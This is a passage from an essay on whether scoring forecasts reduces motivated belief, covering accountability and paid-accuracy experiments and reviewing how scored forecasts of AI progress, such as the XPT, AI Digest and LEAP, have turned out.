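The gap also took time to appear. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. We would expect this if people learn from being graded, and one-session experiments couldn't have detected it. Dropout may have contributed, though. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed in the study, compared with 78% of the process group, and the people who left may have differed from those who stayed.

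The process group did better at persuading others, which isn't surprising, since half of the process score depended on how useful forecasters outside the experiment found the explanations. When such forecasters read an explanation, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time if it came from the process group, 9.9% if it came from the hybrid group and 8.2% if it came from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

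Forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, whichever group they were in. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines, was the least accurate of the three. Good forecasters may link to sources because they have read them, but forecasters rewarded for links can add them without reading much.

### What the random assignment covered

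The evidence is weakest on the comparison that matters most for AI, between scored and unscored forecasters. The three trained groups on the main platform were randomised, and everyone in them learned how the questions turned out. Comparing these groups shows the effect of holding people accountable for accuracy instead of process, but it can't show how they would have done without accountability.

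The researchers relied on the separate platform for that, and their published account is inconsistent. They say they randomly assigned its forecasters to outcome accountability or to none, but in reporting the result they write that participants "were not randomly assigned to the control condition" and were not well matched. The platform's forecasters also differed from the 1,850 in that they had joined after reading press coverage of the tournament and had passed fewer entry requirements.

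Even a perfectly random split wouldn't isolate the effect of accountability, because the unaccountable group also received no training or feedback. Training probably isn't the explanation, since untrained forecasters on the main platform did as well as trained ones when they were accountable for accuracy. Feedback is harder to rule out, because people can use it to correct their overconfidence even if nobody else sees their results. People who get no feedback may also lose interest and stop updating their forecasts, which would worsen their scores because the researchers scored forecasts every day a question was open.

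The researchers concluded that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability, relative to no accountability. But they combined a gap from one platform with a gap from the other to get this figure, so it depends on the comparison they describe as poorly matched. The randomised result is more modest. People who answered for accuracy made a better group forecast than people who answered for process, and slightly better individual forecasts.

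### From world politics to AI

The findings apply most directly to short-term AI questions with numerical answers, such as benchmark scores, chip sales or company revenue a few months ahead. Organisers can ask dozens of these a year and return scores quickly, as the tournament did. The researchers suggest their results apply best where luck matters moderately, such as in forecasts 12 to 24 months ahead. They leave open whether the results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn, as with long-range AI forecasts.

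The tournament also measured accuracy, not motive. Most of the volunteers presumably didn't care whether the World Health Organization would confirm an Ebola case in the European Union, so they had little motivated belief for scoring to reduce. A test of motive would need forecasters who want a particular answer. Researchers could, for example, have recruited Russians and Ukrainians, scored a random half of each group, and checked whether scoring brought the two groups' forecasts about annexation closer to each other and to the truth. For AI, researchers could score a random half of a company's staff on their forecasts of when its next model will reach some level of ability, and check whether the scored half were less optimistic about their employer.

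The evidence that comes nearest to this is discouraging. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, covers a series of studies on tasks where luck matters a great deal, or where politics encourages motivated reasoning. In general, accountability didn't improve performance on either kind of task and sometimes made it worse, although certain types of accountability helped in some settings. AI risk has both features. Nothing in the tournament contradicts this, since the volunteers' gains came on questions that few of them had a political reason to get wrong. (Payment for correct answers is a different incentive, which researchers have also tried on partisan questions.)

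A large workplace trial is another reason to be careful about relying on laboratory results. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) covers 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. The researchers found no evidence that holding managers accountable narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and racial-minority employees. They think the result is unlikely to be due to too small a sample or inattentive managers. Similar accountability wording did change people's decisions in an online experiment, where the choices were hypothetical.

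That trial didn't test scoring, because no later outcome could prove a manager's performance rating wrong. The managers resemble experts asked to justify an estimate of extinction risk more than experts forecasting next year's benchmark results. Telling experts that someone will review their extinction estimates may change very little. Experts who forecast benchmarks are judged against a result that they can't know in advance and that doesn't depend on pleasing anyone, which is close to the unknown audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. But colleagues, whose views they may know, will still read the forecast long before it resolves.

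## Whether paying for accuracy changes beliefs or only answers

Most volunteers in the Good Judgment tournament had no reason to hope for one answer over another. Political scientists have run experiments with people who do have a reason. They ask Americans factual questions on which one answer makes their party look good, and pay a randomly chosen group for correct answers. People who keep giving partisan answers that cost them money probably believe those answers, but if payment makes partisan answers rarer, it is harder to tell why.

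### Paying partisans for the right answer

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, cite a survey from 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% since 1980. Over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Some of the Democrats who didn't say it had improved may have believed their answer, while others may have known the truth but not wanted to give a Republican president the credit.

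To separate the two, Prior and colleagues ran nationally representative surveys in 2004 and 2008. Each had five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt or the price of gas, with a time limit to stop people looking up the answers. A random group earned $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Of the people invited, 80% finished the first survey and 93% finished the second, and there was no sign that payment affected who finished.

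George W. Bush was president both times, so Republicans flattered their party by overstating how well the economy was doing, and Democrats by understating it. Among unpaid partisans, 39.6% of answers erred in their party's favor and 28.1% erred against it, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Among paid partisans the bias was 6.1 points. Payment reduced the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half, but given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

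In 2008 a third group received no money for correct answers but read a short message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research. The table compares the three groups.

| 2008 survey | No incentive | Request for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flattering own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
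| Errors in the other direction | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The request reduced bias about as much as the money did, but it hardly increased the number of correct answers, because people made fewer errors in their party's favour and more errors against it. These results are less certain than the combined ones, because Prior and colleagues used a one-tailed test, and neither reduction in 2008 would pass the usual, stricter two-tailed test. If they hold up, anyone surveying AI experts could remove some partisan answers with a well-worded request, without waiting years to score their forecasts.

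The wording of the question may also matter. Half of the people in the 2008 survey saw versions of the questions that mentioned President Bush, and the incentives worked only about half as well for them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to keep the names of companies and their critics out of forecasting questions where possible.

In a separate pair of experiments, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid people for answering "don't know" as well as for correct answers. Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 30 cents. Someone with no idea which of four answers is right would earn 25 cents on average by guessing, so they do better by admitting ignorance. Without the 30 cents they would guess, and a guess that flatters their party has the same expected payment as any other. Small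 payments of both kinds sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real", and that Americans know little about politics but often realise how little they know.

### Insincerity, effort and guessing

The simplest explanation is that partisans knew the right answer but gave a loyal one unless they were offered $2 for being correct, which would be motivated reporting. Prior and colleagues also leave room for another explanation. Many people have never memorised the unemployment rate and have to work out an answer. A Democrat can do this quickly by reasoning that a Republican is president, so unemployment must be high. Payment gives them a reason to distrust that shortcut and search their memory for something better. In that case, the payment changed what they believed, at least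 while they were answering the question.

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those who knew the most about politics gave the most biased answers. With payment, that relationship disappeared, while people who knew little answered much as before. We would expect this if knowledgeable partisans had the facts and weren't using them. But it doesn't show whether they were hiding the facts or hadn't bothered to recall them, because trying harder to remember would also help knowledgeable people most.

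A paid answer may also be insincere in the opposite direction. A Republican who is convinced that the government manipulates its debt figures can still earn $2 by giving the government's number. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks a benchmark is a poor measure of AI ability will predict the benchmark score if that is what the organisers grade, and need not change their wider view of AI.

These explanations concern beliefs that people improvise in a minute and drop for $2, which are a very mild case of motivated belief. They have little to do with the engineer who gave up another career and has spent years explaining away disappointing results.

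### Gaps that survive payment

Later experiments found less insincerity. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, paid people for correct answers and let them search for information before answering. Insincere answers widened the partisan gap in factual knowledge only modestly. Payment also had no effect on the partisan gap in where people looked for information, as those who were paid still preferred the sources their side usually prefers.

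Even if scoring makes people think harder, the extra effort helps less when they spend it reading sources that already agree with them. Someone forecasting AI risk who wants a good score may read for an extra hour, but will probably spend it on the newsletters and researchers they already trust.

One possible reason the results differ is how much people already believed before the survey. Prior and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions, but even on the multiple-choice ones only about a third of answers were correct, so many people were probably guessing. A small incentive can easily change a guess, but it has less effect when people already have an opinion or can find support for one.

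The gap that remains after payment exists partly because Democrats and Republicans follow different news. A payment of a dollar or two may also be too small to outweigh the pleasure of supporting one's party. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) quotes Peterson as saying that divisions might shrink more on topics where being wrong has very serious consequences.

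COVID-19 was such a topic, and the two researchers tried the same design on it in July 2020. Penalising people financially for answers they knew to be wrong didn't reduce the disagreement between the parties. The gap in knowledge was smaller among people who personally worried about catching the virus but larger among the elderly, who were in the most danger, so high stakes evidently don't guarantee careful beliefs. AI risk may be an even harder case, because accurate beliefs about AI do little to protect the person who holds them, unlike accurate beliefs about a virus, which can help an elderly person avoid some of the danger.

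Paying for accuracy has worked better with forecasts of inflation. People are unlikely to find next year's inflation rate already reported in a newspaper that shares their politics, and few tie their identity to a particular number. Payment shrank the gap between the expectations of the two parties' supporters by about 70%, and the difference between their averages was no longer statistically significant. Their answers were still spread out differently.

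### Bad news that fades

Offering people an incentive for accuracy only when they answer may be too late, because by then they have forgotten some of the evidence. The economist Florian Zimmermann tested this in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). People took an intelligence test and were told how they ranked against others. Good feedback raised their opinion of themselves, and the effect lasted. Bad feedback lowered it at first, but the effect had largely faded a month later. People also recalled bad feedback less well than good. Incentives for accuracy reduced this bias.

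That result is more encouraging than the surveys of partisans, since people care about their own intelligence and dislike bad news about it. It also suggests that a person can accept an unwelcome fact and later forget it. A forecaster who cuts their estimate after a disappointing model release may drift back to the old number within weeks without seeing any new evidence.

People can sometimes adjust their predictions to allow for a flattering memory without correcting the memory itself. Students predicting their entrance exam scores also relied on biased recall, but they deliberately lowered their estimates, which ended up about right. Forecasters could learn to do the same if they had enough graded questions about their employer's products to see that they were consistently too optimistic.

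### Debaters who convince themselves

Much of the work in AI policy is persuading others, and competitive debating shows how that can affect a person's own beliefs. Debating competitions assign sides at random, so if the two sides' beliefs differ afterwards, the assignment probably caused the difference.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced debaters at two international competitions. Debaters came to believe facts that suited the side they had drawn, and became more confident that their position was right. An earlier version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reports that they learned their side only shortly before the debate and that their willingness to donate shifted towards causes that matched it. The change appeared before the debates began.

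The researchers paid debaters for accurate answers, so misreporting their beliefs would have cost them money. The debaters still leaned towards their assigned side when the payment was ten times larger, and an hour of hearing the opposing arguments didn't remove the effect either. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies of self-persuasion, but they are still striking because the debaters had prepared only a little and knew their sides were random.

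Motive may not be the whole explanation. Someone preparing to argue that a policy works will spend the time thinking of reasons why it works, and could be convinced by that one-sided set of arguments without wanting the conclusion to be true. But the hour of debate should have balanced the arguments, so the shift's survival counts against this explanation. Debaters may also have discounted their opponents' arguments, which would make motive part of the explanation again.

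The distinction matters little in practice to anyone grading their forecasts, because debaters sincerely believe the biased number either way. Larger prizes would help if debaters were lying or lazy, but the results of the tenfold increase in prizes suggest that neither was the main problem.

### Forecasting and more moderate politics

Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes have proposed that forecasting tournaments could change people's wider views over time. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), gives the example of someone who says Donald Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. The researchers expected that having to give probabilities instead would make people more moderate in their politics and lead them to see their opponents as more moderate too.

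According to a summary by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original tournament, people who actively forecast events in US domestic politics over two years had less polarised policy preferences than people who didn't forecast. They also attributed more moderate attitudes to the other side. But some of this difference could come from who keeps forecasting for two years, because people with more polarised views may be more likely to get bored and quit.

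A later tournament offers some evidence on whether meeting other views is what moderates people. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, analysed 518 members of the public who predicted figures such as carbon dioxide levels and the US poverty rate. The organisers randomly showed them either similar or varied forecasts and explanations, supposedly from teammates but adapted from experts' answers. Seeing varied views didn't make people more accurate or warmer towards political opponents, and those who saw similar views rated conservatives more warmly.

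Everyone in Chen's data made forecasts, so the comparison can't show what effect forecasting had. Participants also rated their feelings right after a session of at most 90 minutes, long before any results came in. The two-year tournament may have worked through repeated feedback, which Chen's participants never received.

Moderation would be an odd measure of success on AI risk, even if people's beliefs really changed. If one person thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain and another thinks it nearly impossible, a tournament that moves both to 50% has made at least one of them less accurate, quite possibly the one who was right. Policy preferences also depend on values, which forecast outcomes can't prove wrong.

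### Betting on the climate

Climate change is closer to AI risk, because people disagree about a long-term danger while related events happen every week. In *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023) had people bet on such events and measured whether their concern about warming changed.

Their first study, in 2018, had 143 participants after 17 exclusions, about half of them climate sceptics. The researchers randomly assigned 70 people to receive $20 each to bet with for two months, while the other 73 did not bet. Betting had no overall effect on concern. Among the bettors, those who won more bets became slightly more concerned, equally so for believers and sceptics. This is strange if the market is seen as teaching climate science, because every bet had someone on each side and a sceptic could win by betting against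 warming. One possible explanation is that winners enjoyed the subject more.

The second study was larger and had a better comparison group. In summer 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 1,005 people to bet on either climate events or sports and entertainment. They had already excluded another 615 people whose concern was at or near the top of the scale and had no room to rise. For 35 days participants received one new question a day, such as whether California would have more than 5,500 wildfires by a certain date, and could bet up to $1 on it.

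At the end, concern was 0.12 points higher in the climate group on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for where people started. Support for action on climate change was 0.13 points higher. The climate group also averaged 10.0 correct answers on a climate quiz, compared with 8.4 in the other group. Cerf and colleagues describe the effects as small.

About a third of the people dropped out or bet too little to count, 32% in the climate group and 36% in the sports group. Although the rates are similar, different kinds of people may have left each group, because someone tired of hearing about global warming has a reason to abandon the climate market but not the sports one. Even without that problem, the climate market's average effect on everyone assigned to it would be about 0.08 points if it had no effect on the people who left.

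In the first part of the second study, the researchers set the bet thresholds badly, and almost all the early bets resolved in favour of the predictions a climate sceptic would make. Participants then made more conservative bets, as people learning from feedback should. Their concern about climate change still rose, and how much they won made no significant difference to it.

So the feedback changed the forecasts, but the change in concern had another cause. A plausible one is reading about wildfires and heatwaves every day, especially as the climate group learned so much. To test the effect of scoring, the researchers would have needed another group who answered the same climate questions without being paid for accuracy or shown the results. Without that group, we can't tell whether answering the questions each day would have changed concern just as much.

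The same separation could easily occur with AI. Someone who forecasts benchmark results every week might learn from their scores that progress is slower than they expected, and lower their next forecasts. They might also become more worried about catastrophe, because they spend so much time reading about what the models can do. Neither change would be irrational in itself, but an organiser who saw better benchmark forecasts couldn't conclude that the forecaster's views on catastrophe had become less motivated.

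### People who argue about AI for a living

Incentives worked best on the partisans who knew most, but this result may not carry over to AI experts. The partisans were answering questions about the present, and many of them probably already knew the facts. An expert asked whether AI will outperform every human by 2029 has no such fact to recall or conceal. Payment can stop the expert from giving a number they don't believe, or persuade them to think for longer, but they still have to form a judgment from evidence they have been collecting for one side.

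Debaters are the better comparison, though self-persuasion is probably stronger in AI advocates. A debater may argue for one motion in the morning and against another in the afternoon. Someone who does communications for an AI company, or for a nonprofit that wants to stop AI companies, argues the same side for years and would lose their job by switching. They also chose that side, usually because they already found it convincing. Preparing to debate each other may have pushed Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates of 20% and 50% further apart.

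A company or nonprofit could test this on its own staff. It could ask new employees for scored forecasts of AI progress over the next year, randomly assign half of them to write the public case for fast progress and half the case for slow progress, and then ask for the forecasts again. Paying some people in each half much more for accuracy would show whether money closes any resulting gap between the two halves' forecasts. If it didn't, the organisation would have a good reason to get its forecasts from people who don't argue its case in public.

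## How scored forecasts of AI have turned out

Several groups have collected AI forecasts with set resolution rules and later compared them with what happened. The forecasters mostly underestimated progress, including those with no obvious reason to want AI to develop slowly.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT brought together 169 experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in a team of experts or a team of superforecasters, then joined a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI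 released ChatGPT.

The 172 questions ranged from benchmark scores a couple of years ahead to human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so it also offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what others would forecast.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four were about how well AI would do on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

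| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single low probability in this table would be weak evidence, but the four together are stronger. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four couldn't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Both groups probably underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

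Part of the reason may be that they expected the industry to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and experts by 6–20%, while Epoch's range was 34–91%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.4 and growth of 91% by seven. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable for years and that large companies were cutting back. People with nothing at stake could have found these arguments convincing.

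### Equal accuracy from different mistakes

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate technology.

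Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But even after months of reading and discussion, the typical individual forecaster didn't beat a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, on these questions. Many of the questions favored such formulas because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

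Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts can cancel individual errors, but not a mistake that most of the group shares, such as expecting language models to improve slowly.

Participants' accounts suggest that incentives didn't always lead to careful thought. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback, by which time the commenter had forgotten the reasoning. Another stayed partly for the money. A third commenter gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject or unusually patient.

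### The contests that Steinhardt organised

Forecasters also underestimated language models before the XPT. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a prize contest to forecast the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. For June 2022 the forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, but the actual score was about 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the actual score was above 67%. But they overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering.

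Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the contestants did. After seeing the results, he registered new forecasts for June 2023. These and the combined forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were well calibrated. A group of AI experts did somewhat worse because they were too confident, and a group of superforecasters did worst, partly because they underestimated progress on MMLU.

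Steinhardt's improvement looks like learning from feedback, but the evidence covers only two benchmarks and one year. Anyone who followed AI could read about the 2022 surprise without having entered a contest, so the news alone may have been enough to change forecasters' minds.

### A contest among people who expected fast progress

Most people who entered a contest to forecast AI in 2025 had an allegiance in debates about AI, whereas superforecasters have no obvious one. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited the 421 entrants, mainly through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI analysed the results. About three-quarters of entrants had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all entrants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than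 a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

If wanting to be proved right about AI distorted entrants' forecasts, we would expect them to predict too much progress. The table compares the median forecast for the end of 2025 with the result. Entrants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

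| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
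| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The entrants were close on most of the benchmarks and overestimated only SWE-bench Verified. Altogether, about 77% of their ranges contained the answer, which is close to the 80% they were aiming for. (This is less reassuring than it looks, because there were only seven answers, and one surprising answer can make a hundred ranges wrong at once.)

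The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was also partly luck. During the contest, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it. Combining the two groups put the overall median almost exactly on the result.

On Cybench, some entrants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They overcorrected for the companies' motives. The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. The true combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many entrants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still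 too low.

Entrants in the contest also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Entrants were especially wrong about biology, where they doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. Forecasters on questions like these have to predict both what a company's products can do and what the company will say about them.

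### What entrants could gain or lose

The organisers ranked entrants on a public leaderboard, but entrants could choose to stay anonymous and so could do badly without public embarrassment. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Eli Lifland, who works there, agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

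Lifland, who marked the forecasts, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Having someone with well-known views on AI mark forecasts about it is a weakness, even if he marked them fairly. Benchmark scores also leave some room for interpretation, though less than most questions do. Epoch AI's analysis first gave 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and testing other models might have produced a higher score.

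Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, came 41st of 413 ranked entrants and 8th of the 138 who forecast before o3. Kokotajlo's colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th. All three did well on Cybench and on public concern. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, and Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they expected too much progress. These errors fit their public arguments, but all three still ranked high, so their strong public views didn't stop them from making good one-year forecasts. Entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

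### A panel that forecasts every month

One-off contests give forecasters few chances to learn. LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Repeated surveys of the same people could eventually show who is accurate and whether forecasters improve. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the organisers say they look forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believe about other topics.

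So far, outcomes have tended to exceed the panel's near-term forecasts. In late 2025, LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The question counts the best score achieved, so the 2026 result can't be lower than 33%.

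A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four top models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that combined total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers. The panel was still wrong, but an error of three problems sounds much less dramatic than an error of four years.

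Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the LEAP survey asked about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened, the highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

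On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already too low, and the other two groups' medians were only about 20 minutes above the new figure, with more than seven months of the forecast period left. In the same survey, the median expert expected the measure to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, and the measure had just doubled with a single model. However, the measure moves in jumps because it depends on when one company lets METR test one model, so the pace of those three weeks is a poor guide to the following years.

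The superforecasters now expect this measure to rise faster than the experts do, the reverse of the pattern on the XPT's benchmarks. They have also changed their views on AI's wider effects more than the experts have. LEAP respondents rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed.

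People who care about their accuracy should respond this way after underestimating something. But the superforecasters had started with lower forecasts, so they had more to correct, and they could see what the new models could do without waiting for their forecasts to be scored.

### A million market forecasts

A much larger study appears to contradict this record. In October 2026 Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published in *PNAS* an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance of the event. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, with deadlines from hours to years away.

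On average, the forecasts were well calibrated. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, reports that they were well calibrated early, while much was still uncertain. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) adds that this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life. But the probabilities were systematically too high for technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections.

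The overall result didn't surprise the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) is less impressed, because well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. This objection applies less to the Tel Aviv data, in which forecasts became more accurate as events approached, mainly because people got better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't.

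A platform can be well calibrated on average and still forecast AI badly, because AI events are a small share of the events it covers. Suppose a platform gives a 10% chance to each of 10,000 events, 100 of which are about AI. If 40 of the AI events and 990 of the other 9,900 happen, then 10.3% of all events happen. The platform looks almost perfectly calibrated, but its AI events happen four times as often as it forecast. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) finds that calibration varied between groups of contracts in a sample of 327,000 from Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, it depended on the subject, the time left until the deadline, and the combination of the two.

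The opposite errors on technology are harder to explain. The XPT's forecasters expected too little from AI, whereas the markets expected too much from technology. Differences in the questions may be the reason. Market questions are typically about whether something will happen by a deadline, such as a product launch, and launches are often late. The XPT's AI questions were about how high a score would go. A forecaster can expect a product too early and still underestimate what it will do. "Technology" also covers much more than AI, and the XPT's forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

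Prices can also stay too high without wishful thinking. Suppose a contract on an unlikely invention costs 3 cents and a trader knows that its true chance is 1%. Betting against it means putting up 97 cents to win 3, for an expected profit of about 2%. If the deadline is a year away, the trader might earn more from a savings account and so not make the bet that would push the price down. A price that is too high for this reason is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

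The two kinds of forecast also differ in timing. Traders can change their minds every day, and the study includes contracts only hours from their deadline. XPT participants fixed their answers in October 2022, and these were compared with events up to almost three years later. If they had been able to update, most would surely have raised their estimates after ChatGPT came out.

Too few AI forecasts have resolved so far to measure calibration nearly as precisely as the market study did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The XPT's four AI outcomes and AI Digest's five benchmarks all depended on the same few companies' models, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated questions would.

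### What the errors suggest about motive

In the XPT, as in Todd's comparison, the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress despite having no evident stake in it. They also expected less change in climate technology, which suggests a reason other than motive, since it is hard to think of a personal interest that would make someone pessimistic about both language models and hydrogen.

The superforecasters may have stayed close to the historical average because that had worked well in earlier tournaments, where predicting dramatic change was usually a mistake. Protecting their reputations is another possible motive, but one participant remembered their teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames", which suggests that few people would have known whom to ridicule.

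The experts' errors are just as ambiguous. They expected more change in their own fields than the superforecasters did, perhaps because they wanted those fields to succeed, or because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to enter it. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. So a motivated belief can score well if events happen to go the way the believer hoped.

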